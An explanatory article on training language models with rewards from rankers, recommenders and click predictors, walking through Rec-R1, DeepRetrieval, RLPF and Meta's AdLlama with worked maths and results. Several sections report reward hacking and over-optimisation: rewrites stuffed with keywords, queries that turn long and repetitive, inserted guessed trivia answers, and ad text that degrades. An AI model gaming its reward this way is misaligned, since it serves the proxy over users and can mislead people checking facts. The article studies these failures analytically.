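# Over-optimisation and feedback loops when a ranking or recommendation model trains a language model

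## What does it mean for a downstream model to train a language model?

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that run search engines, recommendation feeds and advertising systems now use language models to write text for other models, such as search queries for a ranker, customer profiles for a recommender, or advertisements for a model that predicts clicks. They can then train the language model on how well the other model responds. The language model being trained is the *upstream* model, and the model that receives its text and supplies the training signal is the *downstream* model. Most of the difficulties with this method arise because the signal is usually an imperfect measure of what the company or its customers want.

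Suppose a shopper searches an online shop for "warm winter coat". *LESER* (Zhang, Mandal and colleagues, 2025) uses this query to show how ambiguous a short search can be, since it fits a down parka, a waterproof shell and a wool overcoat equally well. The shop's language model might rewrite the query as "insulated down parka hooded". A ranker, a model that scores items against a query and puts them in order, then returns a list of products for the rewritten query. The shop computes a number, called the *reward*, for the quality of that list, and training makes the rewrites that led to good lists more likely.

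Large search engines usually split the ranker's work into two stages. *Large Language Models for Information Retrieval* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a fast retriever that selects candidates from the whole collection and a slower reranker that then orders them. The query rewriter runs before both.

The language model can't simply be trained on examples of good rewrites, because nobody has them. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), who built a query rewriter for video search at TikTok, argue in *CoRe* that no annotator can reliably judge which of two rewrites better captures what a user meant. But the builders can observe how the ranking system responds to each rewrite.

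### Training on a score

Reinforcement learning methods use such a score to update the language model. They treat the model as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. For "warm winter coat", the policy might give "insulated down parka" a probability of 20%, "wool overcoat" 5%, and spread the rest over thousands of other strings. Training samples some of these rewrites, collects a reward for each, shifts probability towards the ones that scored well, and repeats. This requires only the ranker's score, not access to its internals.

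Left alone, this procedure will move the policy anywhere that pays. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual restraint, a *KL penalty* (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence). It charges the policy for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The quantity that training maximises is then

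average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the current policy, π_ref the reference model and β the price of moving. The KL term is the average, over outputs that the current policy writes, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), with x the shopper's query and y the rewrite. Suppose the reference model would write "parka parka down parka" once in a thousand attempts and the trained policy writes it every second time. The log ratio for that rewrite is ln 500, or about 6.2, and β times that amount comes off its reward. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one gives it more freedom to chase reward. The penalty measures distance only. A brilliant new rewrite costs exactly as much as a nonsensical one whose probability has risen by the same factor.

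Three algorithms recur in this literature. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network to predict the reward, then raises or lowers an output's probability depending on whether its reward was above or below the prediction. It also clips each update so that one batch of data cannot change the probabilities very much.

DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. People originally supplied the preferences, but they can also come from a ranker's scores. Wen and colleagues, for example, sample a batch of rewrites for each query and pair the two best-scoring with the two worst.

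GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops PPO's second network. It samples several outputs for the same input, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four rewrites of the coat query with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would get adjusted scores of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 would give the same adjusted scores. Because of the division, a trivial spread in rewards affects the policy as much as a large one, which is a problem if the trivial spread is noise in the ranker. Lambert discusses this bias and a variant that removes the division. Zhang and colleagues use an update of that kind, which only subtracts the average.

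### Measuring the list

To reward a good list, the shop needs a way to measure how good a list is. The most common measure in search research is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant items near the top. In its simplest form, a relevant item at position i earns 1 / log₂(i + 1), and NDCG is the sum of these credits divided by the highest sum that any ordering could reach. Say the catalogue holds two coats that suit the shopper. A list with them at positions 1 and 2 scores 1. If they are at positions 3 and 7 instead, they earn 0.5 and 0.33. The highest possible sum is 1.63, so NDCG is 0.51. A suffix shows how many positions count, so NDCG@100 covers only the first 100. Some papers multiply the score by 100 and would report 0.51 as 51.

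*Recall* is the share of the relevant items that appear in the list, whatever their order. Both lists above have a recall@10 of 1. Not every paper uses this definition. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the query rewriter that the Chinese retailer JD.com has used since August 2025. Their paper, *Relevance Matters*, defines recall as the average number of clicked products per query that the rewrites retrieve. This is a count, so it can exceed 1.

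*Click-through rate* (CTR) is the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times the shop displayed it. Measuring CTR requires people to respond to the items, whereas calculating NDCG and recall requires only a list and a set of right answers.

### Three sources of reward

The system needs information about which coats are the right ones, and the main design choice is where that information enters.

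**A fixed ranker checked against known relevant items.** The shop keeps a dictionary of the products known to suit each training query. It runs the language model's rewritten query through a frozen ranker and computes NDCG or recall against the products listed for the shopper's *original* query. *Rec-R1* (Lin, Wang and Qian, 2025) builds its training method on this arrangement. All the information about quality comes from the dictionary, and the ranker only converts text into a list, so even a crude ranker gives a usable reward. The language model will adapt to the ranker's quirks, but this raises the reward only when it moves the listed products up.

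The dictionary may come from human labels or, as Lin and colleagues suggest for live systems, from click logs. Any faults in the logs carry over to a dictionary built from them. *LEAPS* (2026), which presents a system for Taobao's AI search, describes and addresses one such fault: logs bias query-rewriting models towards frequent queries and leave rare ones badly served. For example, the entry for "warm winter coat" will have thousands of clicks behind it, while the entry for "coat for a broken arm" may have only two.

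A shop without a dictionary can use **the downstream model's own score**, such as the ranker's relevance score for each product or the ad system's predicted probability of a click. Zhang and colleagues at eBay reward a set of expanded queries for the relevance and number of the results it retrieves, each compared with what the original query achieved. This requires no labels, but the reward's only information about quality comes from the search engine's own relevance measure. If that measure overrates ski jackets for every winter query, the reward does too, and nothing outside the engine corrects the error.

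Builders of live systems often include user behaviour in the reward. At TikTok, Wen and colleagues use the deployed relevance model to score a rewritten query against videos that users clicked and videos that users saw but ignored. They base the reward on the ratio between the two average scores, with a smaller term that compares the clicked videos with random ones. At JD.com, Dai and colleagues combine the deployed relevance model's score for the retrieved products with credit for retrieving products that shoppers had clicked after the original query.

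The two designs differ in how easily a language model could game them. JD.com's relevance model compares products with the shopper's original query, so a rewrite can change the relevance score only by changing which products are retrieved. TikTok's relevance model takes the rewrite itself as the query, so the rewrite's wording affects the score directly. The ratio partly guards against this, because wording that inflates every video's score by the same factor barely changes the ratio.

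**A reward model fitted to logged behaviour.** Suppose the shop also wants its language model to write the advertisement for the parka. It has no list to check the text against, but it does have old advertisements that ran in several wordings with the same picture and drew different click-through rates. The shop can fit a model that predicts which of two texts will do better, and use its output as the reward. A model trained to predict a preference or a behaviour for this purpose is called a *reward model*. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained Meta's ad-writing model this way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) applies the idea to Meta's chatbot, where the logged behaviour is a "love" reaction that users attach to roughly one message in a thousand.

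Here the information about quality comes from users, but it enters only once, when the company fits the reward model. When the language model writes something unlike anything in the log, the reward model has to extrapolate.

A reward model and a deployed click predictor are similar, since the click predictor also learned from logs, but they are used differently. A deployed ranker or click predictor decides what shoppers see, so a rewrite that it wrongly favours still works in a sense, because the products do move up the page. A reward model is used only for training, so text that exploits its errors gains nothing in the live shop. General taxonomies do not make this distinction. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) divides rewards into human feedback, mostly annotators comparing answers, and automated feedback from trained models, rules or tools. Clicks do not fit neatly into either category,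 because they come from people who were not asked for a judgement.

### Two loops

Papers in this field often describe their training as "closed-loop", a phrase with two meanings. A system can be closed-loop in one sense but not the other.

In the *training loop*, the language model generates rewrites, the downstream model scores them, and the scores are used to update the language model. These steps repeat within a single training run. Lin and colleagues call this closed-loop optimisation because the score returns to the model that produced the text. Their recommender is fixed, and the set of right answers does not change. No shopper sees a rewrite during the run, and if the result is bad, the shop can discard it and start again from the same data.

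In the *deployment loop*, the shop releases the rewriter, shoppers click on some of the products in the resulting lists, the shop logs the clicks, and the next version trains on the log. Wen and colleagues repeat this loop every week. One version can also influence the next through its rewrites. For the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, Dai and colleagues collect rewrites from JD.com's previous-generation rewriter and keep those that retrieved at least one product that shoppers had clicked. The old model's tendencies therefore shape the new model's starting point. The click data are also limited, because shoppers can click on a product only if some part of the search engine has put it on a page.

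The standard mathematics covers only the training loop. Lambert lists several ways that language-model training simplifies textbook reinforcement learning, including that prompts come from a fixed dataset and that the model's answer to one prompt does not determine the next. This is true within a training run but not across deployments, because the rewrites shown in March affect what shoppers see and click that month, and those clicks affect the data for April. The objective above has no term for that effect.

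The loops also run at very different speeds. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes real-world signals as noisy, sparse and delayed by days or weeks. In the meantime, a training run can score many rewrites, all against an old estimate of what shoppers want.

### Reward, metric and goal

The reward is the number that training pushes up. The *metric* is the measured quantity that the reward stands for, such as clicks or ranking quality. The *goal* is what the shop or the shopper wants, which the metric only approximates. *Over-optimisation* means training so far on an imperfect reward that the metric falls, or the goal is served less well, while the reward still rises. *Reward hacking* is a related fault, in which the model earns a high reward in a way that does not serve the goal.

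How much the reward can differ from the metric depends on where the reward comes from. If the shop uses NDCG against its dictionary as both the reward and the metric, the two are the same on the training queries. If the reward is a relevance score or a predicted click, they can differ. For example, the language model might learn to produce "coat jacket parka thermal winter warm" because it gets high relevance scores for nearly everything in outerwear. The scores would go up, but the lists would become a jumble and shoppers would click less. Here the reward predicts the metric poorly, and a more accurate scoring model would help.

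Even a perfect click predictor would leave a gap between the metric and the goal. Suppose the policy learns to write "winter coat clearance 80% off". Shoppers click, as the model predicted, but find thin coats that they don't buy or later return. Jiang and colleagues use CTR as a proxy for the conversion rate, the number of purchases per view, because purchases are so rare that the conversion rate is much noisier. Purchases are also a proxy, since a shopper can regret buying a coat. The shop's goal can differ from the shopper's, because the shop may earn more from a $400 parka than from a $90 overcoat that would have served the shopper just as well. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* treats the true objective in recommendation as a latent variable that designers can only infer from how people behave.

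The deployment loop can go wrong even when the reward predicts clicks well and clicks are a fair guide to satisfaction. Suppose the rewriter turns every "warm winter coat" query into "down parka". Shoppers who want parkas click on them. Those who want a wool overcoat see none and leave, so the log records genuine clicks on parkas but not the clicks these shoppers would have made on overcoats. When the shop rebuilds its dictionary from that log, parkas are listed as the relevant products for "warm winter coat". A rewriter that produces "down parka" then scores a high NDCG, and training pushes the next version further towards that rewrite.

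## How does a fixed search or recommendation engine become a reward?

Rec-R1 (Lin and colleagues) rewards a language model's rewrite of a query according to how well a frozen search engine's results match a list of right answers. For example, a shopper types "play station 3". Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters, receives the query and an instruction to reason first and then write a search query in a fixed format. Its long rewrite adds storage sizes, "Blu-ray" and both "used" and "new". The search engine runs the rewrite on the catalogue, and a few lines of code compute the NDCG of the results against the products known to suit "play station 3". On a scale of 0 to 100, the shopper's own words scored 0, a rewrite by GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 7.42, and the trained Qwen model's rewrite scored 78.53. This example was hand-picked, and the average gains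 are smaller.

The retriever here is BM25, a long-established formula that scores a product by how many of the query's words appear in its description, giving rare words more weight. Lin and colleagues also train separate rewriters for BLAIR, a neural retriever that turns queries and products into vectors and returns the products whose vectors are closest to the query's.

Write s for the shopper's input, a for the generated text and f(a|s) for the resulting NDCG. Training then looks for the model parameters θ that maximise

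E[ f(a|s) ], with s drawn from the training queries and a from the policy π_θ(a|s)

The retriever and the list of right answers both sit inside f.

The published objective has no KL penalty, but the implementation adds one with β = 0.001, which barely limits how far the policy can move to raise NDCG. A rewrite whose probability had risen 500-fold would incur a penalty of 0.001 × ln 500, or about 0.006. Moving the only relevant product from rank 15 to rank 14 raises NDCG by about the same amount.

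### One update

The model samples 12 rewrites for each query, but this example uses four. Suppose the catalogue holds one relevant product and the four rewrites place it at ranks 1, 3, 7 and 15. With a single relevant product, NDCG is 1 / log₂(rank + 1), so the four rewards average 0.52 and have a standard deviation of 0.29. GRPO uses this average and standard deviation to adjust each reward, and the adjusted score is called the rewrite's *advantage*.

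| Rank of the relevant product | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| 7 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.64 |
| 15 | 0.25 | −0.27 | −0.93 |

The update raises the probability of every token in the first output, including the reasoning before the query, and lowers the probability of the other three outputs in proportion to their advantages. The second rewrite's probability falls slightly, even though it put the right product third, which most shoppers would be happy with. If the model had not sampled the first rewrite, the second would have had an advantage of about 1.34.

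If all 12 rewrites miss, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. To make this less common, Lin and colleagues train on NDCG@1000, although they test on NDCG@100. A product at rank 150 scores 0 under NDCG@100 but 0.14 under NDCG@1000, and one at rank 600 scores 0.11, so the policy can learn from a query it still handles badly. But because GRPO ignores the size of the spread in rewards, a group split between ranks 150 and 600 affects the policy as much as one split in the same way between ranks 1 and 15, even though shoppers don't scroll to position 150.

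Lin and colleagues train for five passes over the data on two graphics processors, then report results for the checkpoint that scores best on separate validation queries. This is normal practice, but it means their results would not show any later decline in quality.

### What the training achieved

The main test uses ESCI, a benchmark built from Amazon search logs, with 4,510 training queries and a catalogue of 1.37 million products. Scores are NDCG@100 multiplied by 100.

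| Retriever and query | Video games | Baby products | Office products | Sports and outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, shopper's own query | 12.44 | 15.12 | 23.96 | 19.48 |
| BM25, untrained Qwen rewrite | 19.63 | 16.03 | 19.96 | 21.36 |
| BM25, GPT-4o rewrite | 26.06 | 23.05 | 27.98 | 27.38 |
| BM25, Rec-R1 rewrite | 33.89 | 29.27 | 34.61 | 31.92 |
| BLAIR-large, shopper's own query | 15.88 | 15.96 | 21.17 | 18.30 |
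| BLAIR-large, Rec-R1 rewrite | 31.41 | 28.76 | 34.12 | 32.49 |

Once the rewriter is trained, the old word-counting formula does about as well as the neural retriever, and slightly better in three of the four categories. On short queries like these, a good rewriter seems to make up for most of a retriever's weakness.

A second benchmark, Amazon-C4, has long queries in everyday language. Lin and colleagues trained on other product categories and tested on the same four as before, so the model had to generalise. BM25 rose from between 6 and 9 points to between 19 and 21. BLAIR-large started much higher, at 18.9 to 24.9, and gained only 1.7 to 4.6 points. (The paper's comparisons with rival rewriters on this benchmark print the BLAIR-large scores under a BM25 heading, which inflates the lead. With the correct BM25 figure for video games, Rec-R1 scores 18.91 against 13.57 for ConvSearch-R1,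 the best of the rivals.)

Sequential recommendation is harder. The model is given the titles of a shopper's last ten purchases and writes a query for the next one. When the test included only products that had appeared in training, Rec-R1 lost to UniSRec, a specialised recommender. UniSRec put the next purchase in its top ten for 22 of 538 shoppers and Rec-R1 did so for 19, a trivial gap, but the top-fifty counts were 47 and 31. When every product was new, Rec-R1 won by 60 to 37 out of 1,000 shoppers. Lin and colleagues plausibly attribute these results to a specialised model's ability to memorise which products people buy together, which helps only with products it has seen. A language model often has no way to reason from a shampoo purchase to the particular nail file the shopper bought next.

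In re-ranking, the language model ranks the products itself. It receives 16 candidates and writes them in a new order, and the reward is the NDCG of that order. Rec-R1 scored between 53 and 63, ahead of two specialised Qwen rerankers in every category. It beat GPT-4o in three categories and lost in video games, by 53.04 to 61.57. The untrained Qwen model scored 4 to 9. A random shuffle of 16 products with one relevant item would average about 28, so the untrained model was probably failing to write a valid list. Some of the roughly 50-point gain must come from learning the format.

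Narrow training can damage a model's other abilities. In Lin and colleagues' tests, this happened with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to copy example outputs, but not with Rec-R1. They fine-tuned four copies of the same Qwen model on GPT-4o's rewrites. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the original model scored 58.2, the four fine-tuned copies between 30.5 and 35.0, and Rec-R1 60.1. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Rec-R1's score rose from 63.4 to 69.1, while three of the four copies fell by 13 to 28 points. All four copies did improve by 6 to 11 points on HumanEval, a programming test on which Rec-R1's score did not change.

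Reinforcement learning probably does less damage because it only reweights text that the model already produces, whereas copying trains the model to reproduce another model's text. The KL penalty was too weak to be the main reason.

### Can a copy beat its teacher?

Lin and colleagues' more general argument against supervised fine-tuning is that a student trained to imitate GPT-4o can approach its performance but never exceed it. Their proof assumes that the student can represent the teacher's whole distribution of rewrites, that training finds the best possible fit, and that the teacher supplies unlimited examples. Under those assumptions, the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher and so performs equally well.

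Real students are inexact copies, and for them the paper offers a bound:

|J(π) − J(π_g)| ≤ R_max · √( ½ · E[KL(π_g ‖ π)] )

Here J is a policy's average score, π_g is the teacher, π is the student and R_max is the highest possible score. If NDCG runs from 0 to 1 and the average KL divergence between teacher and student is 0.02, their scores can differ by at most 0.1. The bound applies in both directions, so it allows the student to score up to 0.1 above the teacher. This might happen if an imperfect copy doesn't reproduce some of the teacher's errors. In the paper's results, two fine-tuned copies scored slightly higher than their teacher, GPT-4o. One scored 26.87 against 26.06 on video games, and the other scored 28.75 against 27.98 on office products. The other 14 scores were below the teacher's, so the teacher's score is a reasonable rule of thumb for the student's ceiling, though students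 can exceed it in real training.

Builders can also raise the limit on how well the student performs by choosing which examples it copies. Lin and colleagues collected rewrites from GPT-4o and two Claude models and kept only those that scored an NDCG above 0.5. Their student still did worse than GPT-4o in all four categories, perhaps because the filter removed the queries on which every teacher had struggled.

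A further experiment used DPO, pairing the best and worst rewrites from the same three teachers, and the student performed worse than the untrained model. I would not take this as evidence against DPO in general, because the student wrote neither rewrite in a pair.

 

In *RLRF4Rec*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write descriptions of users' tastes, which a recommender took as one input among several. Training the model with DPO on pairs of its own best and worst descriptions helped a little. Ranking quality (NDCG@5) rose from 0.777 to 0.779 on film ratings and from 0.684 to 0.693 on books. They tracked repeated rounds on the film data, where ranking quality levelled off after two.

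The last theorem in the Rec-R1 paper shows that reinforcement learning does at least as well as imitation, but it assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best available policy, which actual training may not do. The experiments are better evidence. Rec-R1 beat every fine-tuned copy on ESCI. It caught up with them after 210 seconds of training, which cost $0.48, while generating the examples and fine-tuning on them cost $15.60.

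### Incomplete lists of right answers

All these scores depend on the list of relevant products. Lin and colleagues argue that using a rule such as NDCG instead of a trained reward model "helps mitigate reward hacking". This is true of the formula itself, which depends only on where the listed products rank. A trained scorer may overrate a rewrite because of its wording, and later sections describe models that copy the query or inflate their scores.

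The weak point is the list of relevant products, because nobody can judge 1.37 million products against every query, and NDCG treats each unlisted product as irrelevant. Suppose three coats would suit a shopper who typed "warm winter coat", but the list contains only one of them. One rewrite of the query puts the listed coat first and fills the rest of the page with ski gloves. Another puts the two unlisted coats first and second and the listed coat third. The shopper would prefer the second page, but in the worked update the first rewrite has an advantage of 1.65 and the second has −0.07, so training favours the first.

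Test scores can't reveal this fault, because the lists for the test queries have the same kind of gaps. The problem is worst in sequential recommendation, where the list contains only the product the shopper bought next, so a query that finds something the shopper would have liked better gets no reward.

One of the paper's side experiments suggests a partial remedy. Lin and colleagues added a reward for the share of retrieved products in the same category as the listed ones, and another for valid formatting. The category reward gives some credit to unlisted coats, including bad ones. NDCG, the original measure, stayed within a point of its earlier level in all four categories. To find out whether shoppers were better off, someone would have to judge the unlisted products.

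### Live search engines

The same kind of reward works on search engines that the researchers do not control. *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained the same small Qwen model to search PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials. The model receives a medical question that names the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome, and writes a search query. A good query should find the studies cited in the published systematic review on that question. Training used PPO, again with a KL coefficient of 0.001.

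On PubMed, searching with the original question found 10.36% of the cited studies within the first 3,000 results. The best earlier system, a larger model fine-tuned on queries from GPT-4o and human annotators, found 24.68%, and DeepRetrieval found 65.07%. On ClinicalTrials.gov, the figures were 18.01%, 32.11% and 63.18%. These gains are much larger than those in product search, probably because both engines are designed for carefully built queries with AND, OR and brackets, which neither the original question nor an untrained model provides.

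The reward rose in steps with recall. A query scored 5 points for finding at least 70% of the studies, 4 for at least 50%, 3 for at least 40%, and smaller amounts down to 0.1 for at least 5%. Below 5%, it lost 3.5 points. A query that found 69% therefore scored the same as one that found 50%, and finding more than 70% earned nothing extra. There was also no penalty for irrelevant results, so a query could score well even if a medical reviewer had to sift through 2,980 irrelevant papers to find the 20 relevant ones.

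The reward did not penalise length either. In one version of the experiment, Jiang and colleagues removed the reasoning step, so the model wrote its query straight away. By step 400 the most common rewarded queries were long and wordy, and by step 600 they repeated phrases such as "ovarian atrophy". This did not ruin the results, as this version still reached 51.90% on PubMed, but it kept the model on a worse strategy. Training and testing also became more than eight times slower. The researchers think that reasoning helped the model explore other kinds of query before it settled on one.

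A subtler problem arose with trivia questions, where the reward depended on how high the engine ranked a passage containing the answer. The model often guessed the answer and put it in the query. For the TriviaQA question set, the paper reports that this happened 41.5% of the time in one place and 56.9% in another. When the researchers removed the guessed answers, performance on that dataset dropped sharply. A correct guess helps someone find a supporting passage, but the metric doesn't measure how misleading a wrong guess is. A wrong guess fills the results with passages about the wrong answer, and a person relying on the search to check a fact may not notice.

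### Writing for one retriever

A rewriter that trains against a single engine learns what suits that engine. BLAIR, for example, learned to match products with customer reviews. Lin and colleagues therefore tried prompting the language model to turn each query into an invented review by a customer who has already used the product, even though the shopper does not own it.

On sports products in Amazon-C4, BLAIR-large scored 24.54 with the shopper's own query. Using a rewriter trained with an ordinary prompt, which asked for the query plus useful extra details, lowered the score to 21.64. With the review prompt, Qwen scored 20.65 before training and 27.40 after. Training with the review prompt also gave the best results in the other three categories.

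The researchers thought of writing reviews. Training with the ordinary prompt never produced them, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already samples sometimes. Once the researchers prompted the model to write reviews, training made the reviews effective. The fake reviews do bring up the listed products and no shopper sees them, so this isn't reward hacking. But this training ties the rewriter to BLAIR, because it doesn't reward text for working with other retrievers. A shop that replaced BLAIR should expect to retrain the rewriter.

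Jiang and colleagues saw a related effect with BGE, a neural retriever whose developers had already trained it on three of the benchmarks. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, BGE scored 82.5 with the original queries and 72.2 with GPT-4o's rewrites. GPT-4o's added terms move the query away from the kind of text BGE was trained on, even though they may look informative to a person. DeepRetrieval reached 84.1 on FEVER and made almost no difference on the other two benchmarks. In one example, it correctly returned the question unchanged.

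### A frozen predictor in place of a search engine

Researchers can measure how much of what a language model learns is specific to its downstream model by giving the trained model's text to a different downstream model. Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLPF* (reinforcement learning from prediction feedback). Their language model, Google's small Gemini 1.0 Nano-2, reads a person's last 50 activities, such as film ratings or book reviews, and writes a short summary of the person's tastes. A larger frozen model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, reads only the summary and predicts which of four options is the person's next activity. The reward is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise.

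This reward is noisy, because a useless summary still earns 1 a quarter of the time. But it needs no example summaries or human judges, since the answer comes from the person's history. The training also includes a KL penalty and a penalty of 0.003 for each token over a target length.

The predictor's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 70.9% on books, from 48.3% to 56.0% on local businesses and from 60.7% to 71.9% on films. It was less accurate with the full history than with the summaries on books (53.0%) and local businesses (50.7%), though the summaries were on average 74% shorter. On films, it was slightly more accurate with the full history, at 73.3%.

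Wu and colleagues then gave the same summaries to PaLM-2 S, which had not been used in training. Its accuracy rose by 9.6 points on films, compared with 11.2 for the original predictor, and by 4.5 points on books, the same as the original. Nearly all of the improvement carried over, so the summaries had become more informative in general. PaLM-2 and Gemini are both Google models and may share quirks, which makes the test a little easier than it looks. Even so, plain-language summaries for a general-purpose reader seem to transfer much better than one would expect of fake reviews written for BLAIR.

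The choice of prediction task mattered more than the choice of predictor. Summaries trained to help predict a person's next activity also improved predictions of their favourite film genre, by 5.7%, and of their ratings, by 3.1%. When Wu and colleagues instead rewarded predicting the favourite genre, accuracy on that task rose by 24.6%, but accuracy on the next activity fell by 7.4%. A summary can correctly give someone's favourite genre but omit what they have watched recently.

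## What changes when the reward is a predicted click?

A search engine can run a new query in seconds, so Rec-R1 could check every rewrite against a list of right answers. A new advertisement has no click-through rate until people have seen it, and measuring it reliably takes many views. Suppose the shop's current parka advertisement gets clicks on 3.1% of its views and a new wording would get 3.3%. The shop would have to show each text about 120,000 times to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. A training run generates many thousands of texts, including plenty that no shop would want to publish.

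Builders use a reward model fitted to the click records of past advertisements, and train the language model to write texts that the reward model predicts will get many clicks. Some of these texts would attract many clicks, but others would get fewer than predicted, and both kinds earn the same reward when their predictions are the same.

The prediction can take several forms. *Interactor* (2026), which writes descriptions for search advertisements, combines a predicted click-through rate between 0 and 1 with yes-or-no checks of the text's quality. *CutAgent* (2026) plans advertising videos for online shops. Because typical click rates differ widely between product categories, it sorts past advertisements within each category into the bottom 30%, the middle 60% and the top 10%, and trains a classifier to predict the level. That prediction makes up 60% of the reward, and the rest comes from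 correct formatting and variety. Meta's ad-writing model, AdLlama, learned from a simpler prediction of which of two texts for the same advertisement would get the higher click-through rate.

### Pairs that differ only in their text

AdLlama is part of the tool businesses use to create Facebook ads. An advertiser types a text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five texts to run, editing them if necessary. Meta's delivery system then favours those that perform best.

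To train the reward model, Jiang and colleagues used records from an older Meta tool that let advertisers submit several texts of their own for one advertisement. Everything else, including the picture, the title and the targeting, stayed the same. Keeping these fixed matters because advertisements for a restaurant and a house get very different click rates whatever their wording. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each, which gave them about 7 million pairs.

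The reward model gives each text y a score r(x, y), where x is the prompt. The scores translate into a probability that one text beats another:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison, and a text that leads by 0.28 has about a 57% chance. Fitting the model raises the probability it assigns to the actual winner of each pair. The researchers also tried predicting each text's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at ordering similar texts.

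The older tool was already showing the better-performing texts more often while it collected the data, so the two texts in a pair may have reached somewhat different people. The pairs are therefore not quite a controlled experiment.

### Why 57% accuracy can be enough

On pairs held back from training, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time. A coin would manage 50%.

The reward model's 57% score makes it look weaker than it is, because chance affects the recorded click rates it was marked against. If two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each is shown 2,000 times, the better text will record the higher rate only about 64% of the time. Even a perfect predictor would therefore score only about 64% on such pairs. Many of Meta's pairs will have had more views or a wider gap, so chance explains only part of the shortfall and the reward model is still weak.

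A weak predictor can also be useful if it has many texts to choose from. Assume that predicted and true appeal follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The share of pairs that the predictor orders correctly is then

½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

An accuracy of 57% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 between a text's score and its true appeal. Choosing the higher-scoring of two texts would raise true appeal by 0.12 standard deviations on average, and choosing the top one of 50 would raise it by 0.49. Reinforcement learning uses the same effect by making high-scoring kinds of text more common over many updates. The calculation assumes the correlation stays at 0.22 for the texts that training favours, which becomes less likely as those texts become less similar to the ones in the log.

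Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, tested a predictor of this kind live at Meta. They did not change the language model's parameters. The language model wrote variations of human texts, a Bradley–Terry ranker ranked them, and the language model used the ranking to write a second batch. After human review, they tested 40 of the resulting texts and 10 human ones against each other as versions of a promotional email sent to 5.1 million people.

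The text the ranker scored highest came 43rd out of 50. Six texts written by the language model beat the best human one. None of the six was in the ranker's top ten, but five were in its top thirty. The winner's open rate was 45.1% higher than that of the best human text. Lee and colleagues conclude that a predictor too noisy to pick the winner can still help assemble a set of texts worth testing.

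That is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Thirty texts drawn at random from the 50 would include at least five of the six winners about 22% of the time. The language model also had 40 chances to produce an outstanding email, while the humans had 10, and only 22 of the 50 texts beat the human average. The ranker had already helped choose the 40, though, and texts that have passed the same filter are harder to order than unfiltered ones. Much of the result clearly depended on the live test, since without it the company might have sent the email that came 43rd.

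### AdLlama's ten-week trial

AdLlama had no live test during training, so its quality depended on the reward model and on how far the researchers let training go. They used PPO to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − α · length(y)

The first penalty is the usual one for moving away from the reference model. The second penalises the number of tokens, because the model tended to write texts that were too long.

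PPO reliably raised the reward model's score, but neither penalty stopped the text from becoming repetitive or irrelevant after a certain number of steps. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation. They chose an earlier checkpoint using a small set of human judgements and a second reward model trained on different data.

Lee and colleagues measured a similar decline without changing any parameters. In an offline study, they scored each batch of texts with the ranker that had guided the writing and with a second ranker trained on separate experiments. One round of revision raised the second ranker's score by 0.355, equivalent to beating the original text about 59% of the time. After two rounds, that gain fell to 0.221, although the guiding ranker's score rose slightly, from 0.317 to 0.330. They stopped at one round in the live system.

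Meta's trial ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024 with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly assigned each advertiser either AdLlama or the model it was built from, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained to imitate rewrites by a larger language model and human contractors. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show whether AdLlama writes better advertisements than people do.

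Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The p-value was 0.0296, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear in about 3% of such trials if the two models were equally good. The size of the gain is less certain, as the reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. Dividing each group's total clicks by its total views, without adjusting for the advertisers' histories, gives rates of 3.04% and 3.44%, a gain of 13%.

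Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, an average of 19.9 against 16.8. The number of advertisements stayed the same, so each one ran with more texts. Jiang and colleagues read this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better.

Having more texts also complicates the main result. Meta's delivery system favours the best text available, and a larger set tends to contain a better best text. If quality is normally distributed, the best of three texts is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four is 1.03 above it. Some of the 6.7% could therefore come from giving the delivery system more texts to choose from. This hardly matters to Meta, because advertisers accepting more suggestions is part of how the product works, but we can't tell from the trial how much better a typical AdLlama text is.

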